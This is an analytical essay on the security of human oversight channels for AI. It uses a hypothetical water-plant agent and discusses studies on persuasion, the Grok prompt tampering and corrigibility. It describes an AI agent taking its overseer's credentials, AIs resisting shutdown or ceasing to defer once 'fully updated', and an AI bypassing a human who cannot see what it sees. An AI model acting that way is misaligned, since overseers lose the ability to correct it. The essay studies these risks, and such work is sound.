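*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) argues that human supervision of AI systems, such as a doctor's review of a diagnostic program's output, gives attackers a new target. These supervisors can shut the AI down or correct its parameters, which an advocate can't, but an attacker seeking control of the channel would use much the same methods against an advocate.

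They treat oversight as if it were software and diagram who sends what to whom. They then check the diagram against STRIDE, a standard list of security threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They also take from earlier research a list of what an overseer needs: an understanding of the AI, the power to intervene, control over her own actions, and the right intentions. The second list is more useful for sorting the ways an overseer can be captured, because most of them work by taking one of these things away from her.

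A thief with the advocate's credentials takes away her control over what is done in her name, because the system records the thief's actions as hers. In Ditz and colleagues' hospital example, a forged email that appears to come from IT support persuades a doctor to give up the password for remote access. An impersonator might instead intercept the advocate's messages and change them before they reach the system. Ditz and colleagues also consider an AI agent that uses badly secured tools to get its overseer's credentials. At a plant with several agents, an agent that did this could write to the channel that the others believe.

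Coercion also takes away the overseer's control over her actions, but she keeps her credentials. Bribery changes her intentions, and in the extreme case the plant hires someone who was malicious from the start. Ditz and colleagues point out that a bribed or coerced overseer who can edit the logs can hide what she did. They also mention that poor working conditions make an honest person less attentive.

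Other insiders may not need the advocate's cooperation. Ditz and colleagues list three ways into an oversight system: users' logins, overseers' logins, and access by superiors. At the plant, a technician who maintains the software that marks the advocate's messages could mark his own message as hers. A manager could tell her what to write. The manager might not think of himself as an attacker if he believes a faulty sensor is a minor matter and wants the agent to stop raising it.

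An attacker who can't capture the channel may still be able to block it by flooding the network. During the attack, an agent designed to be sceptical of everyone except the advocate would be worse off than one that had never had a channel.

Ditz and colleagues' analysis is theoretical and includes no estimate of how often any of these attacks would succeed. It does show that a secure marker solves little of the problem. An unforgeable marker stops impersonators, and good login security stops many thieves, but neither helps when the advocate herself lies.

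### An honest advocate who has been deceived

An attacker could also mislead the advocate about the situation. In Ditz and colleagues' diagram, the overseer receives reports from users, instructions from superiors, guidelines from an advisory board and analysis from her own software. A lie could reach her through any of these, or through the AI if it reports its beliefs to her, as she needs it to. An AI fooled by its sensors would tell her in good faith that four of them agree, and she might adopt the same false belief.

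She may also face AI systems that persuade better than people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI who argued for it, and then rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

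The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They shifted people's ratings by 8.3 points relative to the control group, compared with 7.2 for the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary crowd workers. The AI systems shifted ratings by roughly 13 points. Forty-three of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI. They shifted ratings by 9.7 points, 4.1 fewer than the AI.

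The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of its writing. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were bad at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

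In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

These findings may overstate the risk to the advocate. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and small donations, and their participants were paid survey-takers with no special reason to be on guard. An advocate would know that people might try to deceive her, and she would have a bottle of water, which is better evidence about chlorine than any written argument. The persuaders were also strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues say the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. A stranger writing to the advocate to deceive her would be competing with colleagues she has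 worked with for years.

But she can't test everything herself. If she hears of a parasite in the reservoir, she is likely to rely on a laboratory report and a conversation with whoever sent it, and the results for that kind of situation are more worrying. The AI's effect fades with time, but this is little comfort because an attacker at the plant needs the advocate to believe a lie for perhaps an hour, long enough for her to pass it on. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

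### Grok's system prompt, May 2025

Three months after the episode with the censored sources, someone changed Grok's prompt again. On May 14, 2025, users who asked about baseball salaries or the name of a television channel got an answer followed by remarks on a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that courts there have rejected. According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, someone bypassed the company's review process at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI didn't name the person.

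The repair was quick, but its exact timing is unclear. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the remarks stopped within a few hours, and Cheddar reported that they appeared to have stopped by Thursday, May 15. xAI said when the change was made but not when it was fixed, and ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

The case is strong evidence for premise 3 because one edit affected answers to people all over X, whatever they had asked. Jennifer Golbeck, a professor at the University of Maryland, said in an interview that it didn't really matter what you said to Grok.

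The Grok incident is weaker evidence that a captured channel makes an AI *believe* things. Grok said its prompt had told it to accept the genocide as real, but *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* warns that chatbots don't reliably report their own instructions. The replies collected by Nolan and Smith (2025) in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* mention that courts and experts blame general crime, and in one Grok describes itself as sceptical of both narratives. So whoever changed the prompt got the topic into unrelated replies without getting the model to endorse the claim. A model specially trained to believe what its prompt states might have accepted it more readily.

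The attacker was also clumsy. Golbeck suspected that someone had meant to plant the answer but had made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often than intended. Users noticed because Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about television. If the edit had changed only Grok's answers to questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

However, whether premise 3 is true depends on the channel's design. A system prompt normally applies to every conversation in a product, but a privileged channel doesn't have to. The water plant could have one advocate for one agent, so an attacker who captured her channel would reach only that agent. But a developer who wants to warn every copy of its model about a new kind of fraud needs a shared channel, and an attacker who captured it could reach every copy too.

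A lie told to every copy is more likely to be noticed than a lie told to one, which partly makes up for its reach. If $n$ copies each take $r$ consequential actions an hour on the basis of a lie that goes unnoticed for $t$ hours, they take $nrt$ bad actions. To use invented figures, suppose each copy takes one such action an hour. A lie that reaches 10,000 copies and lasts two hours leads to 20,000 bad actions, while a lie told to a single copy that lasts 30 days leads to 720. The first lie would have to be caught within about four minutes to do no more damage than the second. Simultaneous errors are also harder to recover from, since a city whose water has failed can ask its neighbours for help only if their agents haven't received the same message.

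### The Associated Press account, April 2013

Grok's attacker had hours, but a compromised trusted source can do damage in minutes. At 1:07 p.m. on April 23, 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that the attack followed attempts to trick the agency's staff out of their passwords. The Dow Jones index fell from 14,697 to 14,554, or about 1%. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that companies in another index, the S&P 500, briefly lost $136.5 billion in value.

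The Associated Press (2013) put out a correction at 1:12 p.m., five minutes after the false report. Twitter suspended the account after about 15 minutes and some 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). Prices recovered almost as quickly as they had fallen.

This is close to the definition of a privileged channel, with traders in place of the AI. The same sentence from an unknown account would probably not have moved the market. It's less clear how much of the selling was automatic. MIT Technology Review's *More Reasons to Clean Up Tweets* (2013) mentions "hair-trigger trading algorithms" in passing, but doesn't separate the trades made by programs from those made by people. Automated traders did operate in that market, and a program that sells on a headline is a fair stand-in for an agent that acts on a trusted message,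 but the case doesn't show how easily the programs were fooled.

The correction worked partly because the Associated Press had other ways to reach the public. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the false report never appeared on the agency's news wire, which media outlets worldwide use as a source, and that the agency issued its correction from another account. The White House also denied the story. Anyone who doubted the tweet could therefore check it against several good sources. An agent that ranks one channel above all its other sources has no comparable way to check what that channel tells it. If the attacker has already told the agent that the shift engineer is an impostor, the agent may treat her attempt to correct the error as further evidence of the attack.

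Markets also recover from false information unusually easily, since a price that falls on a rumour can rise again once people stop believing it. If the plant's agent sends out under-treated water for five minutes, correcting the mistake doesn't undo the exposure of people who have already drunk it.

### Access built for wiretaps

The Salt Typhoon intrusions, which came to light in 2024, look like another warning. Hackers whom American officials link to China broke into several US telephone companies and reached the systems that the companies keep so that authorised investigators can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Like the advocate's channel, these systems gave trusted people powerful access that then had to be kept from everyone else.

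But wiretap access lets an intruder listen to conversations, while the advocate's channel would let an intruder send messages to the AI. Eavesdropping doesn't give the people overheard any false beliefs. The remedy is different too, because a correction can replace a false belief but can't make a stolen secret secret again. So the intrusions show that outsiders can gain access meant for trusted people, but not what happens when outsiders use such access to lie.

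The comparison better fits the other half of the advocate's job, which is to read what the AI reads. An intruder who could read the same material could learn the plant's private business and choose a believable lie to send through the sensors, even if nobody wrote anything false in the channel.

### What an attacker gains from a more trusted channel

Premise 4 is nearly a matter of arithmetic. Let $V$ be what it is worth to an attacker to have the AI act on a lie, with $b_{\text{ord}}$ and $b_{\text{ch}}$ again the chances that it believes a claim from an ordinary input and from the channel. If the AI can't tell the attacker's messages from the advocate's, capturing the channel is worth

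$$V\,(b_{\text{ch}} - b_{\text{ord}}).$$

The gap in brackets also measures how much the channel helps an honest advocate. With the earlier figures of 0.3 and 0.9, capture is worth $0.6V$. If the AI's action would bring the attacker £1 million, the attacker could profitably spend up to £600,000 on getting control of the channel, enough to fund a long phishing campaign or a large bribe. Cutting $b_{\text{ch}}$ to 0.5 would lower the value of capture to £200,000, but it would also remove two thirds of the channel's benefit.

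A more trusted channel attracts more determined attackers, so designers can't treat the chance of capture as fixed when choosing how much the AI should believe the channel. The effect may be small for a channel at a plant that nobody has a reason to attack, and large for a channel to every copy of a widely used model.

The symmetry between the advocate and the attacker breaks if the AI can judge messages by their content. Suppose it believes 90% of true corrections but only 50% of lies, because some lies are implausible or conflict with things it can check. The advocate then keeps her full benefit, while the attacker's gain falls to $0.2V$. Premise 4 still holds, but it applies fully only to an AI that judges messages solely by who sent them.

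### Guarding one known channel

Defenders of the channel can answer that it is easier to monitor because they know where it is. The plant's engineers can store every message that arrives through it, limit who can write to it, and ask the advocate each evening whether the messages under her name are hers, but they can't inspect every web page, email and sensor reading that might mislead the agent. After the May incident, xAI took similar steps. It began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could review changes, promised additional checks on employees who edit them, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

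xAI's own record suggests that guarding one channel is harder than it sounds. The company already had a review process in May, and someone got around it. Users on X were the first to spot the problem in both February and May, and a private channel at a water plant has no such audience. Then, in July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and made antisemitic remarks, and xAI temporarily took it offline, PolitiFact reports. This time the cause was a flawed update and not an attack, but it stayed live for 16 hours, according to NDTV.

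A public log helps only if it contains what the AI actually received, and xAI's log also had a gap. One line xAI blamed for the July failure told Grok not to be afraid of offending the politically correct. Willison, who blogs about software, found that this line was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. He suggested that xAI publish new prompts automatically, since its manual process was plainly inadequate.

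These failures all happened at one company over a few months when it was changing its product quickly, and a water plant might well do better. But even a perfect log is of limited use against a deceived advocate, because it will show that she sent the message, and she will confirm that if asked.

### Channels that already exist

The best reply to the argument is that developers can already change what an AI believes without a formal channel. They can write false statements into its system prompt or train it on false documents, and outsiders often can't see them do it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared seven AI companies as of July 2025 and found that only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts. Anthropic's published prompts covered its web and mobile apps but not the interface other businesses use to access its models. Google DeepMind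 and OpenAI published none for their leading systems. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had released their models' weights, so others could run the models with their own prompts, but didn't disclose the prompts for their own hosted services.

Refusing to build a privileged channel wouldn't remove these risks, because the people who control widely used AIs can already editorialise them on the fly. During the May incident, the investor Paul Graham wrote that it would be really bad if they did. A formal channel would at least come with a named advocate, a duty to tell the truth and a record of what she said. If developers also agreed to make factual claims to the AI only through this channel, there might be fewer ways to deceive the AI than before.

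That last condition matters a great deal, because a company that adds an advocate and goes on editing its system prompts as usual has only added another way to manipulate the AI. The new way is also likely to be more dangerous than the old ones, because developers would train the AI to believe the advocate, whereas Grok could be told to accept a false claim and stay sceptical. The advocate also may not work for the developer. The company that made the plant's agent could always have deceived it, but a channel would let the city's engineers, and anyone who can bribe or threaten them, do so with the same authority.

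The reply therefore works well for a channel that stays inside the developer and replaces less strict practices, but badly for one that gives people a power they didn't have before. In the second case premise 5 could plausibly be true, especially if the channel reaches many copies and the AI never questions it. But the argument concludes only that a channel "can add more risk". Turning that into a reason not to build one would take an estimate of how often people capture such channels compared with how often ordinary lies succeed.

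## How far an AI should believe the channel

So far, the strength of the AI's belief in the channel has been a number its designers choose. Probability theory gives a way to calculate what that number should be from how reliable the advocate is, how often attackers capture the channel, and how likely the claim seemed before she made it.

### Updating on a message

The calculation is easiest with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A claim with a 20% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 4. When a message $m$ arrives, what matters is how much more probable that message is if the claim $C$ is true than if it is false. This number is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says to multiply by it:

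$$\underbrace{\frac{P(C\mid m)}{P(\text{not }C\mid m)}}_{\text{posterior odds}} = \underbrace{\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}}_{\text{prior odds}}\times\underbrace{\frac{P(m\mid C)}{P(m\mid \text{not }C)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

A message that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should change nothing, however confidently its sender words it.

Suppose that when attackers are spoofing the water plant's sensors, an honest advocate says "spoofed" with probability 0.9. She misses the other attacks because she doesn't test the water in time. When the sensors are fine, she says "spoofed" with probability 0.001, perhaps because of a dirty bottle. (These figures, like all those for the plant, are invented.) The likelihood ratio is $0.9/0.001 = 900$. If the agent's prior odds of spoofing were 1 to 1,000, the posterior odds are 900 to 1,000, so the agent should think her warning is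 47% likely to be true. The probability is this low, even for such a careful advocate, because real attacks are so rare that her false alarms are about as numerous as her true warnings.

Now add a 1% chance that an attacker has captured the channel, and suppose that the attacker says "spoofed" half the time, whatever the truth. Then

$$P(m\mid C) = 0.99\times 0.9 + 0.01\times 0.5 = 0.896,$$

$$P(m\mid \text{not }C) = 0.99\times 0.001 + 0.01\times 0.5 = 0.00599.$$

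The likelihood ratio falls from 900 to about 150, and the agent should believe the message at only 13%.

Across 100,100 occasions, 100 of them involving spoofing, the agent would receive about 90 true warnings and 599 false ones, of which 99 are honest mistakes and 500 are lies. Only about 13% of the warnings would be true. A 1% risk of capture therefore produces about five times as many false warnings as the advocate's honest mistakes do.

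The same message deserves much more belief if its claim was already plausible. Suppose a downstream meter has disagreed with the sensors all night, so the agent's prior odds that the claim is true are 1 to 20. After the warning, the agent should put the probability at 88%, compared with 98% if capture were impossible.

The risk of capture also limits what a better advocate can achieve. Even if she never missed an attack or raised a false alarm, the ratio would be only $0.995/0.005 = 199$. Repeating the test doesn't remove this limit. If she tests a second bottle and sends the warning again, the ratio for the two messages together is about 161, assuming an attacker who lied once would lie again. The second test guards against her mistakes, but most of the remaining doubt is about whether she wrote the messages. A second advocate with her own channel would address that doubt directly.

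An implausible message should also make the agent suspicious of the channel. If the prior odds of spoofing are 1 to 1,000, a warning raises the probability that the channel has been captured from 1% to about 73%. If the odds are 1 to 20, that probability rises only to about 10%. Silence is evidence that there is no attack, because the advocate usually reports attacks and is usually silent otherwise. With these figures, hearing nothing cuts the odds of spoofing to about a tenth of their prior value, so an attacker who can block the channel without the agent noticing makes it more confident in the false readings.

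### The dilemma of correction

The AI most needs correcting when it is firmly wrong. But an AI that is firmly wrong gives the truth very low prior odds, and the lower those odds, the less a cautious AI will believe the correction.

Attackers can make the agent less likely to believe the advocate's warning without touching the channel. Suppose the agent starts with odds of 1 to 100 that someone is spoofing its sensors, and a warning would raise its probability of spoofing to 60%. The attackers first send a forged calibration report, which the agent considers ten times more likely if the sensors are working than if they are being spoofed. The odds of spoofing fall to 1 to 1,000, and the same warning now raises the probability to only 13%.

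Designers could train the agent to believe the channel more strongly than this. But starting from prior odds of 1 to 1,000, a warning would need a likelihood ratio of 9,000 to justify 90% belief. False warnings, whether lies or honest errors, would have to arrive on no more than one occasion in 10,000. If designers can't make the channel that reliable, training the agent to believe it anyway lets through more corrections but also more lies.

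A similar problem appears in research on whether an AI would let people overrule it. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob doesn't know how much she would like it and treats every value from −10 to 90 as equally likely, so it is 90% confident that she would want the hotel. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Rob asks and always obeys the answer, and the answer always reflects what Alice wants, the expected value is only slightly higher, at 40.5.

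Neth then supposes that Alice's answer is misleading with some small probability $\varepsilon$, because of a noisy line, a lie or self-deception. Obeying her is now worth $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$, so if $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better by not asking. The threshold drops quickly as Rob becomes more confident. If the possible values run from −1 to 99, so that Rob is 99% sure the value is positive, the threshold is about 0.01%.

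Rob's reasoning is sensible if its starting beliefs are sensible, but Neth points out that the reasoning can look very bad if those beliefs are strange. This is a problem at the plant because the attackers have tampered with the agent's starting beliefs. Even if the agent reasons perfectly from a forged calibration report, it will dismiss the advocate for what look like good reasons.

However, the agent doesn't have to believe a warning to act on it. It should heed the warning if the posterior odds that it is true exceed the harm of heeding a false warning divided by the harm of ignoring a true one. A 13% probability gives odds of about 0.15, so the agent should heed the warning if a false alarm would do less than about 15% as much harm as a missed attack. Asking for another bottle of water easily passes this test. Returning to the fixed dose may not, because during a real shortage it could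 do as much harm as the attack. The dilemma therefore remains mainly for actions that would be disastrous if the message were a lie.

### A year with and without the channel

To decide whether to have a channel at all, rather than how much to believe one message, designers would need to compare the total harm over a year with and without it. Suppose that without a channel the agent acts on five planted falsehoods a year, each of which does 1 unit of harm. The channel corrects 60% of these, leaving 2 units. But each year there is a 2% chance that an attacker captures the channel and sends a lie, which the agent believes with probability 95%. If believed, the lie does 200 units of harm, because it lets the attacker do something that spoofed readings couldn't. This adds $0.02 \times 0.95 \times 200 = 3.8$ units of expected harm, for a total of 5.8 units with the channel, compared with 5 without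 it.

If the agent checks messages before acting on them, it might accept fewer true corrections but far fewer lies. Suppose the channel then corrects 50% of the falsehoods and the agent has a 30% chance of believing a lie.

| | Harm from ordinary inputs | Expected harm from capture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Channel, almost always believed | 2.0 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Channel, with messages checked | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.7 |

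So the channel makes things worse if the agent almost always believes it and better if the agent checks. More generally, let $N$ be the number of falsehoods that succeed without the channel, $h$ the harm from each and $k$ the share that the channel corrects. Let $q$ be the yearly chance of capture, $\ell$ the chance that the agent believes the resulting lie and $H$ the harm if it does. The channel reduces harm when

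$$N k h > q\,\ell\,H.$$

The break-even capture rate is $3/190$, or about 1.6%, for the agent that almost always believes its advocate, and about 4.2% for the agent that checks. The conclusion about the first agent isn't robust, because lowering the assumed capture rate from 2% to below 1.6% would reverse it, as would lowering the harm from the lie from 200 to 150. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities for a real channel, so the inequality is more useful for showing what to measure than for reaching a conclusion.

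The agent can always ignore the channel, so extra information need not hurt it. Neth describes a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, which says that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, provided the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. If such an agent knew the true rate of capture, it would demand more evidence before an action that could do 200 units of harm if the advocate were lying. The loss in the second row therefore comes from an agent that trusts its advocate too much, either because its designers underestimated the risk or because they trained it to believe her whatever the stakes.

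### When attackers respond and advocates err

Since a more trusted channel attracts more attackers, the capture rate isn't really fixed but depends on $\ell$, and the condition becomes

$$N k h > q(\ell)\,\ell\,H.$$

Belief in lies now attracts more capture attempts as well as making each capture more harmful. Suppose the capture rate is proportional to $\ell$ and is still 2% when $\ell$ is 95%. If checking cuts $\ell$ to 30%, the capture rate falls to about 0.6%, and the total harm is 2.9 units instead of 3.7. Real attackers may not respond proportionally. If capturing the channel costs a fixed amount, a modest reduction in $\ell$ could stop them by making capture unprofitable, and a further reduction would achieve nothing.

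This changes how much trust is best when the agent can't tell lies from corrections. Suppose it believes both with the same probability $t$. Using the figures above, the channel saves about $3.2t$ units of harm from ordinary inputs but, with a fixed capture rate of 2%, adds $4t$ units from lies. Both terms are proportional to $t$ and the added harm is larger, so the best choice is no trust. If the capture rate were slightly lower, the best choice would be complete trust. But if attackers raise the capture rate in proportion to $t$, the added harm is about $4.2t^2$, and the best value of $t$ is about 0.375, which gives a total harm of 4.4 units. So even an agent that can't judge the content of messages has reason to trust the channel partially when attackers respond to its trust, though checking messages would reduce harm more.

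An honest advocate also makes mistakes, and these can be costly without any attacker. If she sends $e$ mistaken warnings a year, the agent believes each with probability $\ell_e$, and each does harm $d$ when believed, the condition becomes

$$N k h > q(\ell)\,\ell\,H + e\,\ell_e\,d.$$

With the capture rate fixed at 2%, one mistaken warning a year, with $d = 1$ and the same probability of being believed as a lie, would raise the total from 5.8 to about 6.8 for the trusting agent and from 3.7 to 4.0 for the agent that checks. Advocates' errors would matter much more if advocates sent many warnings. Measures against capture do little about these errors, because a mistaken advocate is still the right person using the right channel.

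### Treating extreme reports as less extreme

All of this assumes that designers know roughly what a captor would say. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a decision-maker has some private information and receives a report from an adviser. The adviser is aligned with a known probability $\alpha$, in which case it truthfully reports its beliefs. Otherwise it may report anything. The decision-maker wants the rule that gives the best expected result if the misaligned adviser does as much damage as possible.

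Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to having a "trust region". For a true-or-false question, the region is a range of probabilities. If the adviser reports a probability inside the range, the decision-maker accepts it as reported and combines it with her own information. If the report falls outside, she treats it as the nearest end of the range.

The decision-maker should believe moderate reports completely, even though the adviser may be a liar. A liar wants to push the decision-maker as far from the truth as possible, so he always aims for one end of the range or the other. Moderate reports therefore come only from honest advisers. An extreme report could come from either kind of adviser, so the decision-maker should discount it to the edge of the moderate range.

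Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to order further tests, with advice from an AI that has analysed an X-ray. Suppose that sickness and health are equally likely beforehand, that both kinds of mistake cost the same, and that the doctor's and the AI's estimates are each spread evenly from 0 to 1. For $\alpha$ above one half, the lower end of the trusted range is

$$\underline{\mu} = \frac{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)(1+2\alpha)}-(1-\alpha)}{2\alpha},$$

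and the upper end is $1-\underline{\mu}$. With an adviser that is 75% likely to be aligned, the doctor should trust reports between about 0.36 and 0.64. At 99%, the range is still only about 0.08 to 0.92. At one half or below, it shrinks to a single point, and the doctor should ignore the adviser.

The threshold of one half applies to true-or-false questions, but with $N$ possible states of the world it can be as low as $1/N$. If the question is which of 20 valves has failed, an adviser who is honest slightly more than one time in 20 could in principle help, because a liar can't make every possible honest answer uninformative at once.

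A decision-maker with only two possible actions and no private information should either take every report at face value or ignore the adviser. The probability of alignment required for full trust is one half when the stakes on the two sides are equal, and it rises as they become more unequal. If the adviser is 99% likely to be aligned, full trust is best unless the stakes on one side are more than 99 times those on the other. Partial trust was also never best for an agent facing a fixed capture rate.

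In this model the AI gives the advice and the human decides, whereas an advocate would be a human advising an AI. The mathematics is the same either way, and Dworczak and Smolin mention a case much like capture, in which an adversary intercepts and changes messages between two allies. The basic lesson therefore applies to an advocate too. The AI shouldn't let a single message from her make it certain, however certain she sounds. In the simpler calculation, the 1% risk of capture prevented certainty by holding the likelihood ratio below 200.

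The exact ranges from the medical example don't carry over to a water plant. Suppose the advocate reports a 99.9% chance that someone is spoofing the sensors. An agent using the doctor's rule at $\alpha = 0.99$ would treat this as about 92%, or odds of roughly 11 to 1. If the agent's own evidence gives odds of 1 to 20, it should put the chance of spoofing at about 36%, far below the earlier figure of 88%. The rule is so cautious partly because honest advisers in the medical example rarely give near-certain reports, while a liar would like to give them all the time. An advocate at a water plant might often have good reason to be nearly certain.

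Swapping the roles also weakens the assumption that nobody has tampered with the receiver's own information. When the doctor discounts an extreme report, she falls back on her own examination, which may be incomplete but has not been tampered with. The plant agent would fall back on its sensors, which the attackers may control. If they do, an agent that discounts the advocate ends up relying on the corrupt source.

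Dworczak and Smolin are cautiously optimistic about using AI advice, provided that the human keeps final authority over what to do. When a human advises an AI instead, the AI has that authority. This may be acceptable for choosing a chlorine dose, but many people would object to an AI that discounts human warnings about its own behaviour.

### Fully updated deference

The objection from "fully updated deference" is that if an AI treats human messages only as evidence, it may listen carefully while it has something to learn, then stop heeding people once it thinks it has learned everything they can tell it.

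Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the original argument, which is about an AI's goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building AIs that try to satisfy human preferences without knowing them in advance. If a person reaches for the off-switch, the AI has evidence that it has misjudged what people want, and so a reason to let her switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, replies that the AI would do better by its own standards to refuse, learn what it still needs to know, and then act on its conclusions.

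Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people ask it to shut down, it has reason to listen because they know the colour and it doesn't. It then asks them for the colour, and once they say red, it has no further reason to listen to them.

Russell objects that the AI in this story is certain of something badly wrong, which could happen only if its designers had given the truth a prior probability of zero. He argues that an AI that remained uncertain would ask permission and act cautiously. Yudkowsky answers that even an uncertain AI will stop asking once it no longer expects further evidence to resolve its doubts, and that if it can foresee this, it may protect itself from shutdown beforehand. Astral Codex Ten doesn't take a side, but concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end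 up with a wrong model of human preferences that can't be corrected.

The same thing can happen with facts. Suppose the attackers forge a memo so that the agent believes someone has given the advocate faulty test strips, which always show a normal chlorine level. The agent now expects her to report spoofing whether or not it is happening. If it puts the probability of that report at 0.9 in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the agent reasons correctly when it hears her warning and leaves its belief unchanged. Her warning would also have no effect if the agent gave her claim a prior probability of exactly zero, however large the likelihood ratio.

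Factual mistakes are easier to discover than mistaken goals. An agent that wrongly trusts its sensors will keep getting unexpected results, such as complaints about the taste of the water or a dose that doesn't change the readings. An AI with the wrong goals may notice nothing wrong, because everything can go as it intends. Russell's reply is therefore more convincing for a channel that carries facts than for one that carries goals, as long as the agent has some source of evidence that the attackers don't control.

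A privileged channel for facts doesn't make an AI corrigible, because the AI still judges every correction by its own reasoning. A corrigible AI is one that doesn't interfere when people try to correct it. Arbital's *Corrigibility*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI that wants to make people happy and has narrowed the possible methods to an opiate and a stimulant. When people resist the opiate, the AI takes this as evidence for the stimulant, but it would still stop them from switching it off. The entry argues that the AI should instead recognise that its whole way of reasoning may be flawed, and let people correct it even when this doesn't seem right to it.

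### Messages in the off-switch game

Neth's hotel example is a version of the off-switch game, a mathematical model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. In the game, an AI can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. In the original version, the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the AI and the human each know something the other doesn't.

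In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the code it has obtained is the legacy kind, made for 1.0, or the modern kind, made for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
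| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always waits for the human, her best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 1.75. So an AI that shares the human's goals can have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational human simply because she can't see what it sees.

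If the human can tell the AI which version she has, it can run the code in just the two good cases, for an average payoff of 2. This illustrates two general results from Garber and colleagues. Giving either side more possible messages never lowers the payoff from the best joint strategy, and if the human can report everything she observes, there is a best strategy in which the AI never defers to her. Similarly, if the AI can report everything it observes, there is a best strategy in which it always defers.

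Partial communication has less predictable effects. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which letting the AI tell the human more can make it defer to her less often. The AI is in one of three situations. If it can't send messages, it always defers. If it can choose between two messages, the best strategy is to defer in two of the situations and act alone in the third. The designer of the game can make the two situations where the AI defers as rare as desired. With three messages, the AI can report everything and again always defer. Garber and colleagues also construct a game in which limiting what the *human* can say makes the AI defer less. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

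The results support letting an advocate inform the AI but not command it, since a human who can tell the AI everything relevant loses nothing by letting it decide. But they rely on conditions a real plant wouldn't meet. The human and the AI share the same goals, the human is rational, giving feedback doesn't reduce their payoff, and the game lasts one round. Most importantly, no attacker can send messages in her name. A higher payoff in the model also doesn't guarantee a better outcome in reality because, as Garber and colleagues note, the payoffs may not capture everything the human cares about.

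### Deference by design

One way out of the dilemma of correction is to build an AI that accepts correction regardless of what it believes. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose training models whose overriding goal is to help a designated person, the principal, guide and correct them. Such a model would accept shutdown or a change of goals, explain its reasoning and possible flaws, and ask for advice before doing anything irreversible. If the plant agent were trained this way, it would change course when the advocate told it to, even if it gave her warning a probability of only 13%.

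This gives up the distinction between informing and commanding, so the agent's own judgment no longer provides protection. Someone who took over the principal's role wouldn't need a believable story about parasites or broken sensors. One of Potham and Harms's training examples shows how far the deference is meant to go. A principal tells an AI to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the AI refuses and offers accurate history instead. Potham and Harms label the refusal a failure because the AI is pursuing something other than the principal's ability to correct it.

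Potham and Harms recognise that this puts a heavy burden on the people in charge. They call for certification of principals, audits, legal liability, and technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever the principal commands. Their proposal is a research agenda, and no experiments in it yet show that such models can be trained. If they can, the technical limits would matter most after a capture, since the agent would no longer have a reason to refuse.

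## How language models respond to trusted and untrusted sources

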